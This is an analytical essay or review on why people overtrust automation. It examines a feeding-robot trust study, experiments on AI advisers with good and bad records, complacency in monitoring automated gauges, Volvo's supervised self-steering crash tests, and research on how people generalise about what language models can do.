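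Moving to harder tasks can raise the failure rate very quickly. Suppose the difficulty of a driver's trips follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and her car can handle any trip up to a difficulty of 80. It will fail on about one trip in 740. If her growing trust leads her to choose trips with an average difficulty of 60, it will fail on about one in 44, and at an average of 70, about one in six. She may get no early warning, because at an average of 60 she has about a 50% chance of 30 good trips in a row, and those successes will increase her trust further.

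Success alone does not have to push trust above the calibrated level, although Ullrich and colleagues write that users "inevitably" build up trust beyond it. If the driver's trust followed the share of trips that went well, it would settle near 739 in 740, which is correct for her usual trips. It exceeds the car's capability only when she applies the same figure to the mountain road. The model therefore holds only if people have one general level of trust in a system, instead of separate expectations for easy and hard tasks.

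### The feeding robot

In a study of how trust develops, 110 people, mostly students, imagined going on a 28-day safari and leaving a beloved cat at home with a robot that fed it. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull car journey to another village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked well until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if the participant spent those days in the jungle.

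Before the trip, participants watched a video in which the robot prepared food either properly or badly, and read customer reviews that were either enthusiastic or disappointed. The researchers assigned the four combinations at random. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after seeing the video and reviews, and again after each week.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
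|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 (58.2%) died. Trust rose far more in the first week than in the next two weeks combined, so some successes added more trust than others.

The video and the reviews affected trust more before the trip than a week later. Average trust was initially 6.5 among people whose video showed a good demonstration and 3.5 among those whose video showed a bad one. A week later, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a smaller difference at first (5.3 for good reviews and 4.7 for bad ones), and that difference had disappeared after a week. After the failure, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less (2.98) than those who had read bad ones (3.87).

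Neither the video nor the reviews had a significant effect on checks or deaths, but the groups were too small to rule one out. 64% of the cats died after the good demonstration and 52% after the bad one. With about 55 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 18 percentage points, so the data fit anything from about 6 points fewer deaths after a good demonstration to 30 points more. The effect of reviews on the number of checks narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p was about 0.053). The experiment shows that experience soon outweighed the video and the reviews in people's trust ratings, but it doesn't establish whether a bad demonstration prevents some deaths.

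Participants saw feeding results only on the days they checked. They checked about eight times on average in the first three weeks, so their trust by then was based on about eight observed feedings and 13 days without news. Those 13 days still provided some evidence, since a healthy cat at the next check meant that the robot had not missed several feedings in a row. But participants who checked less often had less evidence and were less likely to find out when the robot failed.

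Checking every second day, an average of 3.5 times a week, would have saved every cat. Participants averaged close to this in the first week, but 2.3 checks a week by the third. If everyone had checked on random days at that lower rate, between 30% and 45% of the cats would have died, depending on whether a check on the third bad day came in time. The actual share was higher, so some participants probably checked often and others hardly ever. Personality may not explain this difference, since *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict how far they relied on AI assistance.

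### What the experiment can and cannot establish

Every participant had three good weeks before the failure. There was no comparison group whose robot failed in the first week, so we can't tell how many cats died because of the good run. At the first week's rate of checking, the same rough calculation gives a death rate between 16% and 29%, so some cats would have died anyway. The researchers also made the car journey boring on purpose, so people may have checked less because they grew tired of it, whatever they thought of the robot.

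The harm was imaginary, and participants could only predict how they would behave in reality. They expected to behave much the same, with an average answer of 2.0 on a scale from 1 ("just the same") to 7 ("completely different"). Pet owners lost the cat less often than others (51% against 63%), but chance could explain the difference. Ullrich and colleagues accept that a real cat might have changed the overall level of trust, but see no obvious reason for it to change the relative importance of experience, reviews and demonstrations. One possible reason is that people with a real animal at stake would read the reviews more carefully.

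The task also never changed. The robot fed the same cat every day, and nothing distinguished the first day it failed from the good days before it. The experiment therefore does not test the last step of the model, in which people move on to harder situations. It also differs from the case of a driver whose car meets its first stationary lorry, because she could have known in advance that lorries were different. At most, the participants overestimated a single success rate. The story did not specify that rate, and 25 good days out of 28 are a poor guide to it.

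Ullrich and colleagues answer the objection that anyone would have trusted such a machine by arguing that real failures follow the same pattern, because they are rare and only a few users experience them. Most people who watch videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel see nothing go wrong, and a skier may cross an avalanche-prone slope safely many times before an avalanche kills him. The researchers wanted to simulate this misleading experience, even if that made the scenario artificial.

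This is a good defence of the design, since a hidden error can hardly arise without a long record of success. But it does not show that the participants were wrong to trust the robot on the evidence they had. That depends on what they could have known beforehand, as it does for the buyers of the narrow system. Half of the participants had seen the robot prepare food badly, so they had a reason for caution that the other half lacked.

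### Proposed psychological causes

Ullrich and colleagues' first explanation for why people read so much into a run of successes is that trusting the robot brings immediate pleasure, while the possible harm is distant and uncertain. Research on consumers suggests that people prefer an enjoyable option to a useful one, especially when they can justify the choice. People can easily justify trusting the robot by saying that it has worked so far.

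They also suggest that people look for evidence that confirms a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. The standard demonstration is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel has an even number. To test it, one must turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about 4% of people get this right. The most common answer is A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could refute the rule. Similarly, a user who wants to know how reliable a machine is should try it on tasks near the limit of its ability, which everyday use seldom includes.

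This explanation fits drivers better than it fits the experiment. Participants could not give the robot a harder task, and every check they made could have revealed a missed feeding. Those who went into the jungle had stopped looking for any evidence, including evidence that would confirm their belief.

Another proposed cause is that people who see success at one task expect ability at others. This is often a reasonable guess about other people, since someone who plays tennis can make a fair attempt at badminton, although a good driver cannot necessarily fly a plane. Machines' skills transfer much less predictably. A robot may be unable to do something that looks easy to a person if its programmers did not provide for it, but people who have seen it do one astonishing thing may believe that it can do anything.

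Ullrich and colleagues think a habit from human relationships may also explain why reviews had so little effect. People reasonably form their own opinion of an acquaintance, because someone may be loyal to them despite having let others down. A feeding robot has no such loyalty to its owner, so other customers' reports about the same model are as relevant as the owner's own experience, and there are many more of them.

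Finally, they consider wishful thinking and dissonance theory, which would explain a traveller who trusts the robot because she would rather go on safari. They compare this to governments that decided to abandon nuclear energy after the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but whose resolve weakened as the memory faded. The comparison is loose, because someone can also support nuclear energy after weighing its risks against those of the alternatives.

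The study tested none of these causes. It compared the effects of experience, reviews and a demonstration, and leaves most of the psychology to later research. Some of these causes would be fairly easy to test. If wishful thinking raises trust, people should rate a robot with the same record more highly when the jungle trips are more attractive. To test generalisation, researchers could add a second task, such as giving the cat medicine, and ask people how well they expect the robot to do it.

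People can overtrust a system without first seeing a run of successes. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues, who filled a building with smoke, set off a fire alarm and had a robot guide people to an exit. People followed the robot even if it had failed in an earlier demonstration, and even when they noticed that it was going the wrong way. In earlier virtual versions, where nobody could be harmed, people had not followed a faulty robot. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may increase trust, perhaps because people are glad to share responsibility for the outcome.

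### AI advisers with good and bad records

Researchers can study the effect of a track record more closely in experiments with language models, because they can decide in advance which of the model's answers will be right. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

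In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students adopted their adviser's answer when it had always been right before, compared with 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. By chance, about 40% would have switched. When the model argued for a false answer after four correct ones, it persuaded 96% of the students.

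These students may have had good reason to trust the adviser. They had answered only about half of the original questions correctly, so an adviser with four right answers out of four was a sensible guide when they were unsure. The instructions warned them that the adviser might be wrong, but this general warning didn't identify which answer to doubt.

Students also had much of their trust in the adviser before it had built a good record. When the reliable adviser disagreed with a student, it persuaded her 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% by the fourth. For the adviser that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on the models tended to start high and fall with evidence of errors, rather than build up through successes. This differs from the model of Ullrich and colleagues, in which trust grows steadily, though a rate that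 starts at 80% has little room to grow.

Jones and colleagues report that feedback made a large difference across their four experiments. Students who learned the correct answers followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Students who did not learn them followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Four false answers in a row did not make these students more cautious, because they had no way of knowing the answers were false. People outside a laboratory are often in the same position, since they tend to ask a language model about things they don't already know.

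The last experiment compared language models with human advisers. Participants followed the models' advice 83% of the time and the humans' advice 65% of the time, and a good record helped the models more than it helped the humans. A good record would probably help both about equally if people simply applied their habits of trusting other people to machines, as Ullrich and colleagues suggest.

Jones and colleagues varied how accurate the first four answers were but not how many there were, and every participant in the cat experiment had the same three good weeks. To measure how the length of a run affects trust, researchers would have to place the same false answer after, say, two, ten or fifty correct ones. This could show whether trust keeps rising or, as the weekly ratings of the feeding robot suggest, levels off early.

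Trust may also fail to rise when people regularly see mistakes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which the reliability of an automated aid changed over time and participants received immediate feedback on their own performance. Their trust did not follow the changes in reliability, and it declined in both groups. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection and react strongly to each error. These results are compatible with trust growing while a system appears to work perfectly, but they show that overtrust is not the usual outcome with every kind of automation. People may well place too little trust in a system that makes frequent, visible errors.

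### Steady reliability and poor monitoring

Experiments on pilots' tasks suggest that people may stop checking a machine properly even when it fails often. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to correct any that the program missed. The researchers told them that the program was not completely reliable.

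For some participants, the program's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 out of 16 faults caught (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these levels every ten minutes. Both groups were about equally good at catching the faults the program missed at first. After 40 minutes, people with the varying program were catching more than 80% of them, while those with the steady program were catching far fewer. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without warning. The people who had used the steady program improved, but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

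A run of successes cannot explain this, because people whose program consistently missed seven of 16 faults did no better than people whose program missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of consistency from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again under the same conditions strengthens that view. A program whose miss rate changes every ten minutes may keep people from forming a fixed view.

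The design may have contributed too. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and if the participant also missed it, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds. A participant who overlooked most of the faults could therefore believe that there had been very few. Like the students who never learned the right answers, that participant would have thought the program performed better than it did.

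The lack of difference between the two steady levels is less certain than the effect of steadiness, because only about six people worked at each level. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a later experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not cure it.

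*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on the same kind of simulation. After about 20 minutes, people whose program had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose program's reliability varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently in both conditions. They could evidently see the faults, so the poor results came from how they divided their attention between the gauges and the other tasks. They may have neglected the gauges because they believed the program would catch nearly everything, or they may have known its limits and still not looked often enough.

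## Wrong belief or lapsed attention

As with the neglected gauges, it can be unclear why a driver failed to brake for an obstacle. She may have been looking elsewhere, or she may have been looking straight at the obstacle and expecting the car to stop. A warning that makes her look up would help only in the first case.

### The Volvo test-track experiments

Researchers at the carmaker Volvo tried to find out how much each problem contributes. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not develop automation. Each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The self-steering car drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane,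 leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The driver could also have glimpsed the object on a curve about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself the whole way but they should supervise it. The drivers became very inattentive. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the object appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it did. The other 29 might have avoided the object without the automatic braking, because the brakes came on two seconds before impact, and many drivers who avoided the object in the later experiments started steering later than that.

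In the other two experiments, the car did not react to the object at all. All 76 drivers received reminders whenever they looked away from the road for too long. In the second experiment, 16 drivers first read a two-page manual, which explained that the sensors had limits and that the drivers had to supervise the car as they would in normal driving. In the third, 60 drivers took a 30-minute class, most of them between a day and two weeks before the drive. They learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Half of the 60 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

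| Experiment | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Class | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes on road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Class | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The reminders had made drivers look at the road more, as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, they did so 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed the videos in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that all but one of the 76 looked at the road throughout the last two seconds.

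The hands-on-wheel rule made no measurable difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, seven of them with their hands on the wheel, compared with seven of the 30 drivers without the rule. With groups this small, the rule could still have prevented a fair number of crashes or caused some. But drivers under the rule didn't start steering any earlier, so it is unlikely to have helped much. Pipkorn and colleagues limit this result to objects straight ahead, since a hand on the wheel may help more when a car drifts out of its lane.

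The experiments had no group that drove by hand, so they don't show how many people would have hit a garbage bag anyway. Pipkorn (2022) later reported, in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, that nobody crashed when drivers got a request from the car to take over before the same kind of event, which suggests that most people could have avoided the bag. These drivers knew that avoiding the object was their job, but the request had also alerted them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of belief from that of attention.

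Drivers may also have worried less about a crash than they would on a public road. A backup safety driver sat in the car, and some of the people who crashed said that this was a controlled test and hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. In the terms used earlier, a small loss L lowers the threshold t, so relying on the car can seem worthwhile even to someone who doubts that it will stop. Some drivers may also have trusted the researchers to prevent an accident, whether or not they trusted the car.

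### What the drivers expected

When the researchers asked the drivers after the drive what they had been thinking, 11 of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One had thought at first that the car might handle it. Another reasoned that it would brake for a direct obstacle because it had braked behind the car in front all along and had made no mistakes. This is the inference from a good record described earlier. He thought following a moving car and stopping for a stationary object were the same skill, but half an hour of following was no evidence that the car would stop for an obstacle.

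Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of these interviews by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. That figure means little unless we know what the drivers who avoided the object expected. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of them "did expect or were uncertain about an intervention from automation", but the sentence is meant as a contrast with the drivers who crashed, so a "not" is probably missing after "did".

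If so, about 14 of the 55 drivers who avoided the object had expected the car to act. With the 20 who expected it to act and crashed, that makes about 34 drivers with a false expectation. Of these, 59% crashed, compared with only one of the other 42. Taken literally, the sentence would make the two groups much more alike, and expectation would explain far less. Under either reading, some drivers must have expected the car to act and still avoided the object, because most of the 46 drivers who reported high trust said they had expected it to act, but only 21 of the 46 crashed.

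The trust ratings show a clearer pattern. After the event, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle crashed. A split this uneven would hardly ever occur by chance.

But the drivers gave these ratings after they knew the outcome. A driver who has just hit a garbage bag may report high trust in the car to explain why she did nothing, while one who steered around it may conclude that she can't have trusted the car much. The bias could also run the other way, since hitting something can lower a driver's trust in the car. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat the link between trust and crashing as an association that may not be causal.

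Their videos are harder to explain away because they show when each driver reacted. The researchers noted when the driver first showed surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretched neck, and then when the driver took the wheel and started to steer.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel (if not there already) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
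| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Drivers in both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but those with high trust began to steer 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that time. The delay is consistent with high-trust drivers seeing the object and waiting for the car to deal with it.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares what it sees with what it expected to see. An object ahead appears to grow as the car approaches it. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects this growth to slow soon. She therefore tolerates more of it before concluding that something is wrong, and by then she may be too close to avoid hitting the object.

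However, the problem with the ratings still affects the timing evidence to some extent. If crashing led people to report high trust, the high-trust group would contain the slow drivers for that reason alone. Among drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust steered only slightly later than those with low trust. This comparison can't settle the question, because anyone much slower would have crashed and been excluded from it.

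A visible mistake by the car did not prevent the crashes either. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have recovered quickly, or that experience with one kind of problem doesn't prepare people for another. The drivers who waited may also have learned that the car corrects its own mistakes, in which case the drift may have strengthened their belief in it.

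### Where the drivers had been looking

The drivers who crashed had not watched the road as well as the others, which suggests that a wrong belief about the car was not their only problem. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the whole half-hour before the event and found three patterns that indicated a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring at it fixedly, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern and applied to 70% of those who crashed. Measuring how much it raised the risk would also require its frequency among the drivers who avoided the object.

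In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed (38%) looked away from the road at some point in the final five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash (7%). Six of the nine drivers who looked away therefore crashed (67%), compared with ten of the 51 who kept looking (20%). Looking away was a strong warning sign, but most of the drivers who crashed had not looked away.

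Drivers can also look at an object without noticing it. In the second and third experiments together, ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object until the car in front swerved, although videos show that their eyes were directed towards it when it first came into view. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for missing something in plain sight because one's mind is on something else. Victor and colleagues mention this explanation but think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly. The cameras recorded only where the drivers' eyes pointed, so the videos cannot show which explanation is right.

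Attention may also explain why some trusting drivers crashed and others didn't. Among drivers with high trust, those who crashed showed surprise later than those who avoided the object. This difference is only a hint, because its p-value of 0.028 did not meet the threshold of 0.01 that Pipkorn and colleagues had set for multiple comparisons. It fits their suggestion that some drivers followed the approaching objects closely enough to notice when the car failed to respond, while others watched the scene more generally.

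The two explanations are hard to distinguish in this data. A driver who believes the car handles everything has less reason to watch the road, so her belief may cause her inattention. Inattention can also sustain the belief, because a driver who rarely looks will miss the small hesitations and drifts that might have corrected it.

### Complacency and optimal checking

Most earlier research on supervision emphasised attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency as a problem that arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. The person attends less to the automated task and so misses the failures. This account fits the gauge experiments well, since people noticed the faults easily when watching the gauges was their only task.

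Competition between tasks could not explain why the Volvo drivers without reminders let their eyes wander for long periods, because they had no other task apart from occasionally answering questions about how sleepy they were and how they felt. Boredom could explain it, and so could a belief that looking was unnecessary.

*Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) raises the more basic objection that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. If a system seldom fails, a sensible person will seldom check it, and will miss some failures through no fault of her own. Showing that she was complacent requires comparing how often she checked with how often an ideal observer would have checked. The definition of complacency used here includes this comparison, because it refers to the real failure rate and the stakes.

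A simple model shows what the ideal might be for a driver. Suppose that dangerous objects the car can't handle appear at random, λ times a second on average. The driver avoids one if she looks up within w seconds of its appearance. Each look costs her k in effort, and a crash costs her L. If she looks once every T seconds, and T is longer than w, she catches a share w/T of the objects. Her average cost per second is then

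k/T + λL × (1 − w/T) = λL + (k − λLw)/T.

When k is less than λLw, the cost falls as T gets shorter, so she should look every w seconds. When k is greater, the cost falls as T gets longer, so she should not look at all. Occasional checking is never the best policy in this model, because the object leaves her so little time that she would probably miss it if she looked only occasionally.

Suppose she has three seconds to react, as on the test track, and such an object appears once in 1,000 hours. Watching the road is then worthwhile if a crash would be worse for her than 1,000 hours of looking up every three seconds. Most people would agree that a crash would be worse. If the car failed only once in a million hours, which is far more than anyone drives in a lifetime, many would reasonably prefer to take the risk.

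For drivers, then, Moray and Inagaki's objection depends on whether one uses the failure rate the driver believes or the true one. A driver who wrongly believes the million-hour figure is acting sensibly, given that belief, when she stops looking. Judged by the true rate, she is complacent because of a false belief. Another driver knows the true rate and agrees that she ought to watch, but still stops paying attention after 20 minutes. A camera pointed at the drivers' eyes would record the same behavior in both cases.

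The model treats every look as equally tiring and assumes that one look is enough to recognise the danger. It also does not apply to a gauge whose fault persists and does damage slowly. Checking such a gauge now and then can be the best policy, and the objection is most convincing in that case.

Even so, the earlier gauge experiment partly answers this. An ideal observer would have watched the less reliable program more closely, but the participants who worked with it did no better at catching what it missed. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and a later experiment did find an effect of reliability. People may adjust their checking in the right direction but by too little.

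### Slow reactions without a false belief

If drivers react late even when they know the car will not help them, a wrong belief can't be the only reason why. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. They told 48 people in a driving simulator that its partial automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each person drove through a town four times, twice by hand and twice with the automation on and their hands off the wheel. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road. In three, the pedestrian or car stopped in time, and in the other three the driver had to act to avoid a collision.

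Most people reacted before a potential hazard became a real one when they drove manually, but tended to wait until the hazard was real when the automation was on. They are unlikely to have kept believing for long that the car would protect them, because they had been warned and then met several hazards that it didn't respond to.

The study design might account for some of the delay. The researchers asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking or steering switched it off. A driver who saw a pedestrian near the kerb therefore had a reason to wait that she would not have had when driving by hand, even if she knew exactly what the car would do.

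There may also be a physical cause. People who steer by hand continually use what they see to guide their movements, and Lee and colleagues point out that automation interrupts this link. They cite a study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster to unannounced failures than those with their hands off. That result differs from Volvo's, possibly because the types of failure differed. Interrupting the link could slow even a driver who is attentive and correctly informed, so this explanation is separate from both wrong belief and lapsed attention.

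Fatigue is another possible explanation, since watching a machine seems to wear people out even when it is their only task. In an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, they did about as well with partial automation as when driving manually. But with the automation on, their performance declined more steeply and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

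Drivers can therefore react slowly without a false expectation, and some of the Volvo drivers expected the car to act but avoided the object anyway. False expectations could still be an important cause of crashes. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do, and a false expectation might raise the risk of crashing in the same way.

Drivers do hold false beliefs, often from the start. In *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), 16 people drove a test car on a public highway near Gothenburg. The car offered partial automation, which they had to supervise, and a simulated higher level (SAE level 3), in which it took over the whole driving task under certain conditions. Participants received written information by email and detailed instructions in the car. They also tried two displays, one designed to make the driver's responsibilities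 clearer.

Participants made mistakes with both displays, such as failing to do what the system required or confusing one level with the other. Novakazi and colleagues concluded from the interviews and from what participants said while driving that preconceptions were a major cause. All 16 participants already drove cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, so they could generalise from experience with a simpler system.

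The study helps explain why the class at Volvo may have failed to change some drivers' expectations. But no participant had to avoid an obstacle, and the researchers inferred the causes of mistakes from what a small group said. The findings support the claim that false beliefs are common and persistent among drivers, but don't show how often these beliefs make drivers fail to intervene.

### How to tell the two apart

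The missing evidence is a record of what drivers believed before anything went wrong. Researchers could get this by asking drivers, during an uneventful trip, how likely the car is to brake for each of several obstacles, such as a slower car, a cyclist and a bag in the lane. The questions might make people more careful, so a second group should drive without being asked. If both groups crashed equally often, the questions probably had little effect on how carefully people drove.

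The researchers would also need better evidence that a driver had noticed the object. They could ask every driver to say aloud what they see on the road ahead, as some driving instructors do. If a driver says "bag" six seconds before reaching one, she has noticed it, which a camera pointed at her eyes can't show.

The most informative drivers would then be those who named the bag in time. If belief matters, those who had predicted that the car would brake for it should steer later than those who had predicted it wouldn't. If only attention matters, both groups should steer at the same time. The Volvo videos are close to this test, and their results support the belief explanation, but the drivers rated their trust too late and may have shown surprise without recognising what they saw.

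Even in this comparison, people who trust cars might differ from others in some other way, such as having slower reflexes. Researchers could rule that out by assigning the belief at random. Before the trip, half of the drivers would watch the car roll into a soft bag at walking pace, and the other half would watch it follow another car. Some drivers in each half would also do mental arithmetic while driving, which would reduce their attention whatever they believed. If drivers who had seen the car hit the bag avoided the next one even while doing arithmetic, the crashes at Volvo were mostly due to wrong beliefs. If the arithmetic made them crash as often as the other drivers, knowing the car's limits would not have been enough to prevent a crash.

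## How people judge what language models and AI agents can do

The Volvo drivers had to judge only whether the car would react to an object in its lane. Someone who uses a language model has to judge many more abilities, because she decides what to ask it. She may want a letter one week and a tax calculation or a contract summary the next, and nobody has tested the model on her mix of tasks. She has to use the answers she has seen to guess which other tasks it can do.

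Such guesses are less reliable for machines than for people, and a language model's skills can be very uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error that users can't see at first. A small change in phrasing can turn a success into a failure. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Models in the tests of Potemkin understanding had such a hole when they defined a concept correctly but failed to apply it.

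People seem slow to learn which tasks an AI system does badly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) notes that language model users similarly tend to decide that a model simply can or cannot do something. People also seem to judge AI systems by what they themselves would do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and their average predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. That experiment was about choices, but the same habit would lead users to expect a model to do well at whatever they find easy.

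The holes in a model's ability matter more because they are hard to see in its answers. A student who doesn't understand a subject often hesitates or writes badly, but a model's false answers usually read as well as its true ones. The review *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warns that this fluency creates an illusion of correctness. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support the warning. Advisers who argued for a true answer were more persuasive than those who argued for a false one only when participants were already very confident in their own first answer. People who were unsure, and so had most use for advice, apparently couldn't tell a sound argument from an unsound one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites another experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

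### The human generalization function

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They use the term "human generalization function" for the belief a person holds about the second question after seeing the answer to the first. In their survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements over 79 tasks from standard tests, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

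When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's estimates for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were more likely to cause a revision. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified the pair that had about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. They also react more to errors. BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

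These beliefs matter because they determine what people ask the model to do. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

performance in use = sum over all questions x of h(x|f) × t(x),

where h(x|f) is the share of question x among those that people give to model f, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not. An ordinary test replaces h(x|f) with a fixed list of questions. Since people choose different questions for different models, a model can do better on the fixed list and worse in use.

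Their example compares two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. Suppose a user has 60 questions on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 10 on multivariable calculus. She sees the first model fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic questions. It gets them all right, so its performance in use is 1. She then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all 100 questions. It gets 70 right, so its performance in use is 0.7. For single-variable calculus, her believed success b(s) is close to 1, but the actual success c(s) is 0.

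Whether the second model leaves her worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does, which the formula omits. The second model gives her ten more right answers than the first, along with 30 wrong ones. If a right answer gains her 1 and a wrong one loses her L, she is better off with the weaker model whenever 30 × L is more than 10, that is, whenever a mistake loses her more than a third of what a right answer gains her. Vafa and colleagues also prove that for any two models like these, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong, there is some pattern of use under which the weaker one does better. The proof doesn't show how common such patterns are.

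To find out how real models fare, they compared eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. Their score rewards belief b in questions the model gets right and doubt about questions it gets wrong:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight α is the cost of a mistake relative to the gain from a right answer, so a person should rely on the model only if her belief is above α/(1 + α). This is the threshold t from earlier, with α in place of L/G. They then divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

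| Belief needed before relying on the model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

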